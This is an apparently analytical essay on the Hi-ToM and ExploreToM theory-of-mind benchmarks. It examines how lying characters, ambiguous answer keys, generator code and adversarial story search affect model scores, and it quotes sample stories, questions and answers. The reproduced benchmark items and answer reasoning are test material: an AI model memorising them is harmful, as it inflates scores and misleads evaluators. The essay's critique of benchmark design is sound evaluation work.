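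He and colleagues do not print the answer, which is the green envelope, but one can work it out by starting from the last name in the question. William left before Charlotte, so he accepts her claim and thinks the carrot is in the green envelope. Hannah heard the claim and knows when William left, so she knows that he accepts it. Jack can work out that Hannah knows this, and Charlotte can tell that Jack has worked it out. Hannah's private lie changes Charlotte's own belief to the blue container, but Charlotte knows that the others did not hear it, so the answer stays the same.

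In this story, Charlotte is lying when she says the carrot is in the green envelope, because she last saw it in the basket. But Noah put it in the envelope after she left, and her claim would have been true if Hannah had not moved it back. Noah believes the carrot is in the envelope because he put it there, so a question about his belief has the same answer whether or not he trusts Charlotte.

### Questions with two defensible answers

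The pear story becomes harder when the question is where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. Isabella believes it is in the red treasure chest, but that answer is wrong because Aiden did not see her move the pear. The remaining candidates are the blue crate and the blue drawer.

The answer "blue crate" follows from the list in the prompt. Aiden put the pear in the crate while Isabella was watching. He knows that she left after him, and if he also knows the trust rule, he knows that she will not believe his claim. He therefore has no reason to think her belief has changed. The answer "blue drawer" follows from the extra assumption in the body of the paper, that speakers believe all their listeners trust them. If the program uses that assumption, a model that reasons correctly from the prompt will answer "blue crate" and be marked wrong.

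Given the information available to a model, the crate is the better answer. The extra assumption has some support, because people who lie usually hope to succeed, and a speaker who expected everybody to see through him would have little reason to lie. But Aiden can expect to deceive three people without expecting to deceive Isabella, who was still in the room when he left.

It is also unclear where Emma thinks Aiden believes the pear is. She accepts his claim that it is in the blue drawer, and people normally accept a claim because they think the speaker believes it. In van Ditmarsch's logic, for example, the listener comes to believe that the speaker believes the message, so Emma would think Aiden believes the pear is in the drawer. But according to the third assumption, everyone tends to lie, and what people say does not affect what they believe. If Emma knows that, she cannot infer Aiden's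 belief from his claim. She would then conclude that he believes the pear is in the blue suitcase, the last place where both of them saw it.

There is a similar problem with what Emma thinks Isabella thinks. By the trust rule, Isabella ignores Aiden, so a program that only checks who accepts the message would leave this entry at the blue suitcase. But Emma now thinks the pear was in the blue drawer when Aiden left, and she knows that Isabella was still in the room. She might therefore conclude that Isabella saw it in the drawer and did not need Aiden to tell her.

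These doubts affect seven of the 20 possible order-2 questions about the pear, each of which names two different characters. The seven are the question about what Aiden thinks Isabella thinks, and the six about what Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin thinks Aiden or Isabella thinks. If somebody else had made the public claim, between four and eight questions would be doubtful, with an average of six. At orders 3 and 4, all the questions that end with Aiden's or Isabella's belief are doubtful, which is two fifths of the possible questions about the pear. Questions that end with Emma's, Charlotte's or Benjamin's belief have a clear answer at any order, since everyone can work out that these three accept the claim.

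The doubtful questions occur only in stories with lies, and only from order 2 upwards. If models use a different interpretation from the answer key, their scores on those stories will fall even if they track everyone's beliefs perfectly. That would widen the lying gap for a reason unrelated to how hard lies are to follow. The number of affected answers, out of 600, depends on which characters the program happened to choose.

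The rule is also unclear when a story has more messages or more chapters. Suppose Isabella first tells Charlotte privately that the pear is in the red suitcase, and Aiden then claims publicly that it is in the blue drawer. Both speakers left after Charlotte, so the rule allows her to believe either. If she always accepts the latest message from anyone who left after her, she believes Aiden. But the rule is based on the idea that characters who leave later have more recent information, which favours Isabella. In stories with several chapters, characters can leave one room early and another late, and the third assumption refers only to "the room". If a listener hears about an object from the first chapter after the second has ended, they could reasonably use the order in which characters left either room.

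### Why anyone would believe a liar

The third assumption is a lot to accept, because people trust anyone who left later than they did even though everyone tends to lie. Gmytrasiewicz's listener considers both how well informed a speaker is and how sincere, but He and colleagues justify their rule only by how well informed the speaker is.

The rule is sensible on that point. Four characters had a turn after Emma. If the program moves the object half the time, the chance that none of them moved the pear is 1 in 16, so what she remembers is probably out of date (unless somebody put the pear back). Only Isabella had a turn after Aiden, so if he were honest, there would be an even chance that the pear was still where he said.

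But Aiden is not honest. If Emma knew that he tends to lie, she would conclude from his claim only that he probably does not think the pear is in the blue drawer. She might still believe it is in the blue suitcase, or she might have no definite belief, which is not one of the answer options.

The third assumption can be made consistent by supposing that the characters do not know about the lying. The order of leaving is the only fact it explicitly says everyone knows, so the tendency to lie could be information for the reader alone. Emma then believes Aiden because she thinks he is honest and knows that he stayed longer. This makes the characters strange, since they often lie but never suspect anyone else of lying. But it explains the order-1 answers and settles six of the seven doubtful questions about the pear. Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin would each think that Aiden and Isabella both think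 the pear is in the blue drawer. Only the question about what Aiden thinks Isabella thinks would remain open.

At order 1, the conflict does not make the answer key unfair, because the list includes an explicit rule about whom to trust. A model that answers "blue suitcase" for Emma because Aiden is a liar breaks that rule. At higher orders, the answer also depends on which of the assumptions the characters themselves know, and the instructions don't specify this for most of the assumptions.

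### What the published code settles

He and colleagues devote one sentence of their appendix to the component that produces the answers, which looks them up in a dictionary that traces each character's beliefs at the different orders. The code is public on Hugging Face, in *Hi-ToM_Dataset / oracle.py*. The dictionary has a separate table for each belief order from 1 to 4, with one entry for every possible sequence of characters. For five characters and one object, there are 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 entries, all initially empty. These include sequences that repeat a name, such as what Emma thinks Emma thinks.

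The file contains commands for reading and changing single entries, but nothing that connects one table with another. When Emma comes to believe that the pear is in the blue drawer, the entry for what Isabella thinks Emma thinks stays the same until another part of the program changes it. In dynamic epistemic logic, by contrast, the answers at every order follow from one description of the event. After Aiden's public claim, the program has to rewrite 468 of the 780 entries, all those that end with Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin, and nothing in this file would detect any it missed.

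The file has no trust rule either. Hugging Face's *Hi-ToM_Dataset* lists several other generator scripts, including `tasks.py`, `actions.py` and `dynamic_actions.py`, and the rule is presumably in one of them. Neither the paper nor the belief tracker shows whether, in the answer key, Aiden thinks that Isabella believes him.

He and colleagues say that they checked the stories, questions and answers by hand for consistency and logical correctness. They do not report the number of checkers, the number of errors found, or any human scores. Such a check should catch an answer that contradicts the researchers' own assumptions, but it would not catch one that depends on an assumption missing from the prompt, because the checkers already knew that assumption.

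A brief web search found no reports of wrong answers in Hi-ToM and no replies from its authors on these points, but it did not cover the issue pages of the project's GitHub repository, where users would normally raise them. The stories and their answers are public, so anyone could settle the question about Aiden by checking a few one-chapter stories with a single public claim and an order-2 question about what the speaker thinks a character who left later thinks. If the listed answer is the place named in the lie, the program uses the assumption that models are never given.

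## How ExploreToM uses messages, and how models score on them

Characters in ExploreToM can speak at any point in a story and appear to be sincere, whereas those in Hi-ToM speak only after they have left the room and always lie. Sclar and colleagues have a language model propose a setting, and a program then arranges events in it and works out the questions and answers. A language model can then rewrite the list of events as livelier prose, but the main scores are for the plain lists.

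The setting consists of characters, two rooms, an object, some containers and a few topics of conversation. The language model suggests all of these in one reply so that they fit together, which avoids odd pairings like ToMi's apples in bottles. The prompt asks for opaque containers, so a character who enters a room cannot see what is in them, unlike in the stories of Nematzadeh and colleagues.

### From one state to the next

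ExploreToM's belief tracker keeps its records as a state with three parts: the world (ws), first-order beliefs (b₁) and second-order beliefs (b₂). An action is a function that turns one state into the next:

a(ws, b₁, b₂) = (ws′, b₁′, b₂′)

Sclar and colleagues illustrate this with "Beth left the kitchen". The program allows this action only if Beth is in the kitchen. Suppose Anne is there with her, while Charles is in another room and believes that Beth is in the kitchen. The action then changes the three parts as follows:

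- **World:** Beth is no longer in the kitchen. Everything else stays the same.
- **First-order beliefs:** Anne and Beth believe that Beth has left. Charles still believes she is in the kitchen.
- **Second-order beliefs:** Anne and Beth each think that the other knows Beth has left and that Charles does not. Charles thinks that everyone still believes she is in the kitchen.

The definition of an action therefore determines all the beliefs up to order 2. Unlike Hi-ToM, ExploreToM has no questions at orders 3 and 4.

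Besides entering and leaving, characters can move an object to another container or room, or change it in some way, for example by salting an apple. Somebody has to program how each action affects beliefs, which limits the number of possible actions. Sclar and colleagues reduce this work by grouping actions that have the same effect. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change how it looks, so one definition serves for both. Poisoning an apple affects beliefs as moving it from a drawer to a fridge does, since those who saw it know and nobody else suspects anything. The language model supplies the particular changes when it proposes the setting.

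### Four kinds of message

The other four actions are messages. A character can pass on news about the world or talk about a topic, either privately or publicly.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| News | Alexander tells Leslie that the map is in the tube | Alexander tells everyone in the room that the map is in the tube |
| Topic | Alexander talks to Leslie about the budget | Alexander talks to everyone in the room about the budget |

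A public message reaches only the people in the room, but a private one can reach someone elsewhere. For that case, the instructions for rewriting stories suggest a phone call or a text message.

News that the map has moved can go out of date, because someone may move it again. For a topic such as the budget, the program records only whether a character knows about it, so once a character hears about the budget, they know about it for the rest of the story.

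One of the stories in the paper shows how news spreads and then goes out of date:

1. Alexander enters the planning department at city hall and puts a large map in a cardboard tube.
2. He privately tells Leslie that the map is in the tube.
3. Victoria enters the planning department.
4. Leslie privately tells Peyton that the map is in the tube.
5. Victoria moves the map to a plastic storage bin.

Alexander is still in the department at the end, so he and Victoria know the map is in the bin. Leslie and Peyton have never been there. They think the map is in the tube, because someone told them so and nobody has told them it was moved. Alexander knows what he told Leslie, so he thinks she thinks the map is in the tube. He does not know that she has spoken to Peyton.

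Leslie's belief comes from a message, but it is false because she missed a later move, as Sally did with the marble. The map was in the tube when Alexander spoke to her. A model has to work out that Leslie believed him and has learned nothing since. Unlike Aiden's lie about the pear, this case does not require the model to separate what a speaker says from what the speaker believes.

### No action for lying

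ExploreToM appears to test whether a model can follow what characters tell one another, but not to test lies. Sclar and colleagues describe news messages as notifications about changes in the world. They list no action in which a character says something she does not believe, and no rule about trust. This evidence comes only from the paper's descriptions and examples, because they fully define just one action, leaving a room, and leave the other definitions to their code.

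A later paper, *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026), gives this reading a little support. It extends a story language of the ExploreToM type with an action called `lie_about_location`, in which a character names a false location without changing her own belief. This addition would probably not have been needed if ExploreToM already had such an action. But *OSCToM* also presents secret observation as an addition, and ExploreToM has had that from the start, so the paper's list of new actions is not a reliable guide to what ExploreToM lacked.

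A message can be false even if the speaker is not lying. If Leslie had called Peyton after Victoria moved the map, she would have passed on an outdated location. If Peyton had seen the move, the program would need a rule for whether Peyton trusts the message. Sclar and colleagues do not say whether a speaker's information has to be current, or what happens when it conflicts with what the listener has seen.

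The ExploreToM paper treats its own messages and Hi-ToM's as the same kind of action. The only difference it mentions when comparing them is that Hi-ToM restricts messages to the end of a story. It does not mention that Hi-ToM's messages are lies, so a reader who relied on this comparison might take a score on ExploreToM's messages as evidence about deception.

### Secret witnesses and distracted characters

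Witnessing was always symmetric in earlier generators, but ExploreToM has two modifiers that can make it asymmetric for a single action. One adds a secret witness, such as someone watching through a security camera. The other removes a witness without the others noticing, for example because that person is looking at a phone.

In another published story, Addison fills a vase with sunflowers in a monastery dining hall and leaves. Charlotte comes in, paints the vase with gold designs, and then glues diamonds around its neck while Addison secretly watches. Addison now knows about the diamonds, but Charlotte does not know that Addison knows.

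Distraction has the opposite effect. If Leslie is looking at her phone while Alexander announces to the room that the map is in the tube, she does not hear him, but he thinks she does. The instructions for rewriting stories mention a distracted character who did not listen, so the modifiers apply to speech as well as to physical events.

They can also make a question ambiguous. The vase story specifies that Addison witnessed only the gluing. Taken literally, this means she does not know about the gold designs, but anyone who watched Charlotte glue diamonds to the vase would have seen the designs too.

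### What the questions ask

Sclar and colleagues list 14 question templates. Six are for factual questions about which room or container the object is in now, was in at the beginning, or was in before a particular event. The other eight are for questions about first-order or second-order beliefs.

| Subject | Order 1 | Order 2 | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | In which container will Leslie search for the map? | In which container does Alexander think that Leslie will search for it? | A container (or a room, in the versions about rooms) |
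| Change to an object | Does Addison believe that the vase has diamonds on it? | Does Charlotte believe that Addison believes this? | Yes or no |
| Topic | Does Leslie know about the budget? | What does Alexander think about Leslie's belief on the budget? | Yes or no at order 1, "knows about it" or "does not know about it" at order 2 |

A question about a topic therefore has two possible answers at either order, while questions about locations usually offer more choices.

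### How the search finds difficult stories

Sclar and colleagues search for stories that a particular model, the target, gets wrong, because choosing actions at random would produce many stories that are easy for models. They use A*, a 1968 algorithm that finds a path with a low total score through a network of possibilities. Each partial story is scored by the target model's accuracy on it, so the search prioritizes stories with more wrong answers.

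The user can also set conditions for the finished story. In the main experiment, each story had two to four people, one or two rooms and at most 15 actions. Two to four of the actions had to move or change an object, or introduce a topic. News messages did not count towards the two to four, because they add no new facts about the world.

The search adds three actions at a time. After each addition, the target model answers the order-1 questions about the partial story, and the program computes

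f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − n/50)

Here s is the partial story and g(s) is the model's accuracy on it. To get n, the program continues the story in 50 random ways and counts how many meet the user's conditions. The search continues with partial stories that have a low f.

For example, if the model answers 40% of the questions on one partial story correctly and 25 of the 50 continuations meet the conditions, then f = 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. On another partial story, the model answers 50% correctly and all 50 continuations meet the conditions, so f = 0.50. The search prioritizes the first story, even though it is less likely to become a valid story. Since h can add at most 0.1, the model's errors usually affect f more than the conditions do.

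The program can evaluate up to 50 partial stories for each story it generates, and it looks at only some of the possible next steps, because the target model must answer a set of questions for every evaluation. It therefore may not find the hardest story. The search also differs from ordinary uses of A* because a model's accuracy can rise or fall as a story continues, whereas the cost of a route can only grow as the route gets longer.

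Sclar and colleagues compared the A* search with the simpler method of generating many stories that met the conditions and keeping the hardest. Both methods had the same budget and used Llama-3.1-70B as the target. The model's accuracy was two percentage points lower on the stories from A*, which were also 1.6 actions shorter on average. The simpler method would therefore have made the scores nearly as low.

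### Do people agree with the answer key?

A search for stories that models answer incorrectly can also select stories with mistakes in the answer key. If the program records a wrong belief for someone, a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong, and the search will treat the story as difficult and favour it. Ambiguous questions have the same effect. It is therefore important to check the selected stories, not just a random sample of the stories the program can write.

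Sclar and colleagues did this with 100 questions on 12 of the selected stories, and the human answers agreed with the key on 99. This is good evidence that most of the models' recorded errors are real. It is weaker evidence about messages, because only three of the nine combinations of actions include news, so a random dozen stories would include about four with news. The researchers do not report agreement separately for those stories.

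ExploreToM repeated the check with 100 questions on 12 stories that a language model had rewritten as prose, and agreement fell to 89%. It attributes the drop to ambiguities introduced in the rewriting, so it recommends the plain lists of events for testing and uses the rewritten stories only as training data.

### Scores with and without news

In late 2024, Sclar and colleagues generated separate stories targeting each of three models: Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B. Each model's stories came from nine sets of permitted actions, with and without the modifiers for secret witnesses and distraction, with 90 stories for each of these 18 combinations. All three models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

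Five of the nine sets show how adding messages to stories about moving objects affected accuracy. All figures are for order-1 questions, and every set also includes characters entering and leaving.

| Permitted actions | Llama | Llama, with modifiers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with modifiers | Mixtral | Mixtral, with modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container moves | 18% | 0% | 40% | 25% | 37% | 33% |
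| Container moves and news | 6% | 7% | 29% | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Container and room moves | 11% | 10% | 9% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Container and room moves, and news | 11% | 7% | 24% | 24% | 3% | 4% |
| Container and room moves, news and topics | 72% | 69% | 73% | 68% | 53% | 47% |

Adding news seems to make stories harder in the first two rows, but not when objects can also move between rooms. Without modifiers, it lowers GPT-4o's score from 40% to 29% and Llama's from 18% to 6%. When objects can also move between rooms, it raises GPT-4o's score from 9% to 24% and leaves Llama's at 11%.

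The table allows twelve comparisons between a set with news and the same set without it. Accuracy is lower with news in four of them, higher in six and unchanged in two. On average, accuracy is one percentage point higher with news.

In their abstract, Sclar and colleagues highlight accuracies as low as 0% for Llama and 9% for GPT-4o. Llama scored 0% on container moves with the modifiers, and GPT-4o scored 9% on container and room moves without the modifiers, so neither figure measures how the models handle messages.

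### Why these scores do not measure the difficulty of messages

Every score in the table comes from stories that the search selected because the model did badly on them. The difference between two rows therefore applies to the hardest stories the search found under each set of actions, and it might be quite different for typical stories. Sclar and colleagues do not report accuracy on stories chosen without regard to difficulty.

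Allowing more actions also gives the search more stories to choose from. If the search were exhaustive and could use or omit the new actions, the lowest accuracy it found could not rise, whatever those actions were. Some of the drop from 40% to 29% could therefore have come from the wider choice of stories, even if news did not make the average story harder.

Accuracy can rise because neither condition holds in practice. The search examines only a small part of the possible stories, and every story in the sets with news must include at least one news message, which excludes some of the hardest stories without news. News might also help a model directly by repeating in plain words where the object is, but the experiment does not show whether this happened.

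In another experiment, Sclar and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 questions from the stories generated for each of the three models, this time including order 2. GPT-4o scored 61% on the stories generated for itself, 68% on Llama's and 74% on Mixtral's. Its score varied by 13 points depending on which model the search had targeted, more than the 11 points it lost when the researchers added news to container moves.

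The 61% is also well above GPT-4o's scores on order-1 questions, which average about 38% over the 18 combinations. If the mix of stories was similar, GPT-4o must have done much better at order 2 than at order 1. The search had looked only for errors at order 1, so this gap could appear even if deeper nesting were the main source of difficulty. Comparing belief orders in these stories would therefore be as misleading as comparing stories with and without messages.

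The wording of the stories also affected scores. When Llama rewrote its own stories as prose, its accuracy on container moves rose from 9% to 45% with news and from 20% to 43% without it, counting only the stories that passed an automatic quality check. Sclar and colleagues say the rewriting sometimes made characters' beliefs more explicit, which would make the questions easier. The search had also selected the stories for errors Llama made on the original wording, so any change was likely to improve accuracy somewhat.

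Story length also complicates the comparison. Accuracy tended to fall or stay about the same as the number of important actions rose from two to four. News does not count as an important action, so stories with news can have more events than stories without it, even when both sets have the same number of important actions. Sclar and colleagues do not report the average length for each set.

Stories with more characters were not harder, and models sometimes answered questions about them more accurately. The researchers suggest that when a fixed number of events is spread over more characters, some characters are barely involved and questions about them are easy. The number of characters is therefore no better than the number of messages for measuring how hard a story is.

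### The high scores on topics

When the researchers added talk about topics to moves and news, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24% to 73%, and the other models also improved by at least 40 points. Talk about topics brings in yes/no questions, which a model can often answer correctly by luck. These questions raise the average for the whole set, so the increase isn't evidence that such talk makes beliefs easier to track.

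The yes/no format is not the only reason topic questions are easier. Questions about changes to objects are also yes/no, yet in the set built around such changes, GPT-4o scored only 25% without modifiers and Mixtral 3%. Scores can fall that far below chance because the search keeps stories the model consistently gets wrong. Topics may be easier because the answer depends only on whether a character heard one conversation. For a change to an object, a model also has to decide whether someone who arrives later would notice it.

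Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left ExploreToM's yes/no questions out of their training data in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* because they found the answers highly biased. When one answer is more common, a model can do well by favouring it.

Lu and colleagues also tested models on 1,066 ExploreToM questions. GPT-4o scored 67% and DeepSeek-v3 65%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, scored 61% before any extra training. The 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter models from the same family scored lower, at 55%, 47% and 59%. On ToMi, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored only 29%.

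Qwen2.5-0.5B scores almost as high as GPT-4o, more likely because the yes/no questions are biased than because it tracks beliefs almost as well. However, Lu and colleagues do not break the results down by type of question or by whether the stories contain messages.

### Interesting questions

Sclar and colleagues call a question *interesting* if its answer depends on which character it is about. At the end of the city hall story, for example, Leslie would search for the map in the tube, while Victoria would search in the bin, so the question of where Leslie would search is interesting. If everyone had stayed in the room and seen every move, the question would not be interesting, because a model could answer it just by keeping track of the map.

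Randomly generated stories yield few interesting questions. The researchers generated 1,000 of them from entering, leaving and container moves, with two to four people and two to four moves. According to their tables, 69% to 87% of the stories had no interesting question, depending on the number of people and moves, and only about one question in ten was interesting. (The paper's text gives slightly different ranges.) In the stories that the search selected, almost half the questions were interesting.

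One would expect these to be the harder half, but all three models did better on them.

| Model | Interesting questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45% | 26% |

Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to keep track of the state of the world, which they would need to do before they could track anyone's beliefs about it. Some of their examples fit this conclusion. In one story, Sarah puts a prototype in a metal filing cabinet while David is in the room. David leaves, and Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. GPT-4o correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet, but it wrongly gave the same answer for Sarah, who had stayed in the room and seen Mark move the prototype.

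The search probably also accounts for part of the difference. Suppose a model names the same container for all four characters in a story. It gets half the questions right if two characters think the object is there and two think it is elsewhere, but all or none right if all four share the same belief. A search for low accuracy will favour the stories where the model gets every question wrong, and those stories contain no interesting questions. The 21-point gap for GPT-4o therefore does not show that differing beliefs are easier to track than shared ones.

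For GPT-4o on container moves without modifiers, adding news lowered accuracy on the uninteresting questions from 43% to 30% but raised it slightly on the interesting ones, from 47% to 50%. These figures cannot cover exactly the same questions as the overall scores, since 43% and 47% are both above the 40% reported for the whole set. But they suggest that GPT-4o's drop came from questions on which all the characters agree, not from those that depend on who had heard the news. Llama got worse on both kinds when news was added, falling from 42% to 36% on the interesting questions and from 20% to 9% on the uninteresting ones.

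## How much lies lower scores on Hi-ToM, apart from length and belief order

Hi-ToM's stories divide into two halves, one with messages and one without. Both halves have the same number of stories of each length and the same mix of belief orders, so a model's lower score on the half with messages cannot be due to more chapters or higher-order questions. This comparison is fairer than one between sets of ExploreToM stories, because nobody selected Hi-ToM's stories for the errors that models make on them.

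He and colleagues tested four models in 2023: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude-instant from Anthropic, and Guanaco, an open model with 65 billion parameters built on Meta's LLaMA. All four are long out of date, but their scores are still useful because later papers on Hi-ToM tend to report only averages over both halves.

### The lying gap in 2023

In the table, "direct" means the model gave only its answer, and "explained" means it also gave an explanation. The last column is the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, assuming 300 independent questions in each half.

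| Model | Prompt | Without lies | With lies | Lying gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | direct | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | explained | 64.0% | 55.7% | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Claude-instant | direct | 49.3% | 42.0% | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude-instant | explained | 52.3% | 40.3% | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | direct | 28.7% | 26.3% | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | explained | 35.7% | 35.3% | 0.3 | 3.9 |
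| Guanaco | direct | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Guanaco | explained | 35.0% | 27.0% | 8.0 | 3.8 |

The average gap is 5.4 points. GPT-4's gap of 4.6 points on direct answers is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Its gap of 8.3 points on explained answers is about two standard errors, which is roughly where researchers usually start to take a difference seriously. Claude-instant's gap of 12 points is the only one that reaches three standard errors.

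These standard errors are rough. The five questions on a story share the same events, so a model that misreads the story may get several of them wrong together, and 300 such questions give less information than 300 unrelated ones. If answers on the same story had a correlation of 0.2, the standard errors would be about a third larger, and GPT-4's 8.3-point difference would be only about one and a half standard errors. But both halves have the same mix of belief orders, which removes some chance variation. He and colleagues do not report standard errors or explain why GPT-4's percentages do not match any whole number of answers out of 300. Perhaps they left out some unusable replies.

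Seven of the eight gaps are positive and none is negative, but the gaps aren't independent evidence because all four models were tested on the same 120 stories. If the 60 stories with lies happened to contain more moves, or more awkward ones, every model could do worse on them for that reason. Nothing in the paper suggests that the stories with and without lies are matched pairs with the same events.

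Scores on stories with lies are lower than on those without by an average of 3.6 points for direct answers and 7.2 for explained ones. He and colleagues suggest that a lie can cause an error in one step of a model's reasoning, which then spreads to later steps. However, the gap is larger for explained answers almost entirely because asking for an explanation raised scores on stories without lies by an average of 3.8 points. On stories with lies, the average barely changed, because a nine-point gain for GPT-3.5 offset losses by the other three models. And if the models answered before explaining, as the prompt told them to, the explanation could not have misled them.

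### Lies compared with belief order

Belief order made a much larger difference than lies. He et al. report that GPT-4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order 0 to somewhere above 20% at order 4.

GPT-4's overall average of 59% gives a second estimate. Order 0 makes up a fifth of the questions, so if GPT-4 got nearly all of those right, it must have averaged about 49% on the other four orders. It therefore scored about 50 points lower on belief questions than on factual ones, a drop roughly eight times its average lying gap of 6.5 points.

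Part of the effect of belief order may be an effect of length. In *Decompose-ToM*, Sarangi, Elgarf and Salam (2025) had models answer nested questions by shortening the story in stages. To find out where Emma thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is, the model goes through the story line by line, keeping only what Emma knows. It then keeps only what Charlotte would know from that shorter version, and answers a factual question about what is left.

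With this method, deeper questions were not harder for the two larger models. Between orders 1 and 4, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77% to 83% and Llama-3-70B's from 74% to 88%. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that lower-order questions leave the model with more of the story to read at the end, including more irrelevant lines that can distract it. Two smaller models still got worse as the order rose, because each extra belief gave them another chance to drop a line wrongly, and that line was then missing from all later stages.

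### Questions that a lie does not affect

The lying gap is an average over all five orders, including order 0, where a lie cannot change the answer. If a model does equally well on order 0 in both halves, the whole gap comes from the belief questions, which make up four fifths of the total, so the gap on those questions alone is a quarter larger. The average gap then rises from 5.4 points to 6.7, and GPT-4's two gaps rise from 4.6 to 5.8 and from 8.3 to 10.4.

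This correction is probably too large. He and colleagues mention that, when models explained their answers, they scored especially high at order 0 in stories without messages. Messages therefore seem to have lowered their scores on factual questions too. A model can make this mistake by concluding that an object is where someone claimed it is. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) read through the reasoning behind newer models' wrong answers and list this as one of five recurring errors, but they do not report how often it happened.

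Lies also leave the answers to many belief questions unchanged. Suppose one of the five characters, picked at random, makes a public claim about the object. Only the characters who left before the speaker believe it, an average of two people, so the claim changes two fifths of the order-1 answers. A private lie changes at most one person's belief, and none if the listener left after the speaker. If lies changed two fifths of the answers at every order above 0, and GPT-4's errors increased only on those questions, its direct gap of 5.8 points on all belief questions would correspond to a gap of about 14 points on those questions.

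The doubtful entries in the answer key could instead make the gap look larger than it is. They affect 23% of the possible questions about the pear, averaged over all five orders. If a model was marked wrong on one in five of these doubtful questions because it interpreted the assumptions differently from the key, its score on such stories would fall by 4.6 points, which is as large as GPT-4's whole gap on direct answers.

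Not all of the messages are lies, although He and colleagues describe them as deceptive. Sarangi and colleagues print a Hi-ToM story in which Liam moves a tomato to the green drawer and nobody moves it again. Carter, who leaves last, then privately tells Emma that the tomato is in the green drawer. Carter saw it there, so this message is sincere. The sentence reporting this message also appears in a GPT-4 reply that He and colleagues quote, so it was probably in the original data.

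If the program picks the place named in each message without checking what the speaker believes, other messages will be sincere too. The half "with lies" then contains an unknown number of sincere messages, and the score gap attributed to lying is a gap between stories with messages and stories without them.

### How joint accuracy enlarges the gap

He and colleagues report many results as joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the lower-order answers are also correct. A small gap in accuracy can become a larger gap in joint accuracy because errors accumulate across the orders.

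The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In this example, lies lower accuracy by five points at every order except 0, and a model's errors at different orders are independent.

| Order | Accuracy without lies | Accuracy with lies | Joint accuracy without lies | Joint accuracy with lies | Gap in joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 80% | 75% | 5 |
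| 2 | 60% | 55% | 48% | 41% | 7 |
| 3 | 45% | 40% | 22% | 17% | 5 |
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 6% | 4% | 2 |

At order 2, the joint accuracy is 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% without lies and 0.75 × 0.55 = 41% with them, so the gap grows from five points to seven. At order 4 it shrinks to two points, because joint accuracy is already too low to fall much further. As a share of the score without lies, however, the loss grows from 6% at order 1 to 36% at order 4. Lies therefore seem to lower the same model's score less at high orders, more at high orders, or equally at all orders, depending on the measure.

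### More lies, more chapters

One chart in the Hi-ToM paper shows GPT-4's joint accuracy for stories with zero to four lies. Accuracy is lower with four lies than with none, by 32 points at order 1, 18.1 at order 2, 16 at order 3 and 11 at order 4. The paper takes this as a sign that lies make the reasoning harder.

The fall at order 1 is much larger than GPT-4's overall lying gap. Multiplied errors cannot explain it, because joint accuracy at order 1 requires only one other correct answer, at order 0, and GPT-4 nearly always got that one right. Some difference is expected, since four lies should lower accuracy more than one, but the stories with four lies are probably longer too.

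The two sample stories in the paper and the tomato story each have one chapter and two messages, so a story with four messages probably has at least two chapters. The stories without lies are evenly divided among one, two and three chapters. Suppose lies made no difference, and GPT-4's joint accuracy at order 1 were 90% on stories with one chapter, 70% on those with two and 50% on those with three. GPT-4 would then average 70% on the stories without lies. If all the stories with four lies had three chapters, it would score 50% on them, and the chart would show a fall of 20 points.

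Longer stories seem to be harder. In the paper's results section, He and colleagues write that performance decreases as story length decreases, but this must be a slip, since they twice write in the appendix that performance falls as stories get longer. They also write that models often overlook moves and conversations in three-chapter stories.

Messages add little to a story's length. Gong and colleagues print a 13-line, one-chapter story with no messages or distractors. The tomato story has 17 lines because it adds two distractors and two messages. Hi-ToM stories average 26.5 lines, so even four messages lengthen them only modestly. Length is therefore a serious problem for the chart but a small one for the comparison between the two halves.

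Each extra chapter also adds moves and containers, and some characters may be missing from it. In a three-chapter, 38-line example from Lu and colleagues, the question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. Chloe leaves on line 9 and takes no part in the later chapters, so the answer is the blue pantry, where the tangerine was when she left. To answer correctly, a model has to recognize that the remaining 29 lines, including five later moves of the tangerine, make no difference. Adding 29 irrelevant remarks to a short story would not test this.

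The chart is also based on few stories. If the 60 stories with messages were evenly divided among one, two, three and four messages, there would be only 15 of each. One story would then account for almost seven points at each order, and the fall of 11 points at order 4 would amount to fewer than two stories.

The falls get smaller from order 1 to order 4, but the highest orders also have few points left to lose. He and colleagues describe joint accuracy as dropping from nearly perfect at order 0 to nearly zero at order 4. The smaller falls therefore don't show that lies matter less for deeper questions. The claim that lies matter more for deeper questions has no better support. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes lies as making Hi-ToM's higher-order questions particularly hard, but reports only overall accuracy on the benchmark.

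### Repeating the first-order answer

GPT-4 often answered a nested question with the same container it had given for the order-1 question. He et al. compared how often it did this with how often the two questions had the same correct answer.

| Order | GPT-4's answer matches its order-1 answer | Correct answer matches the correct order-1 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 20.9% |
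| 4 | 59.8% | 22.2% |

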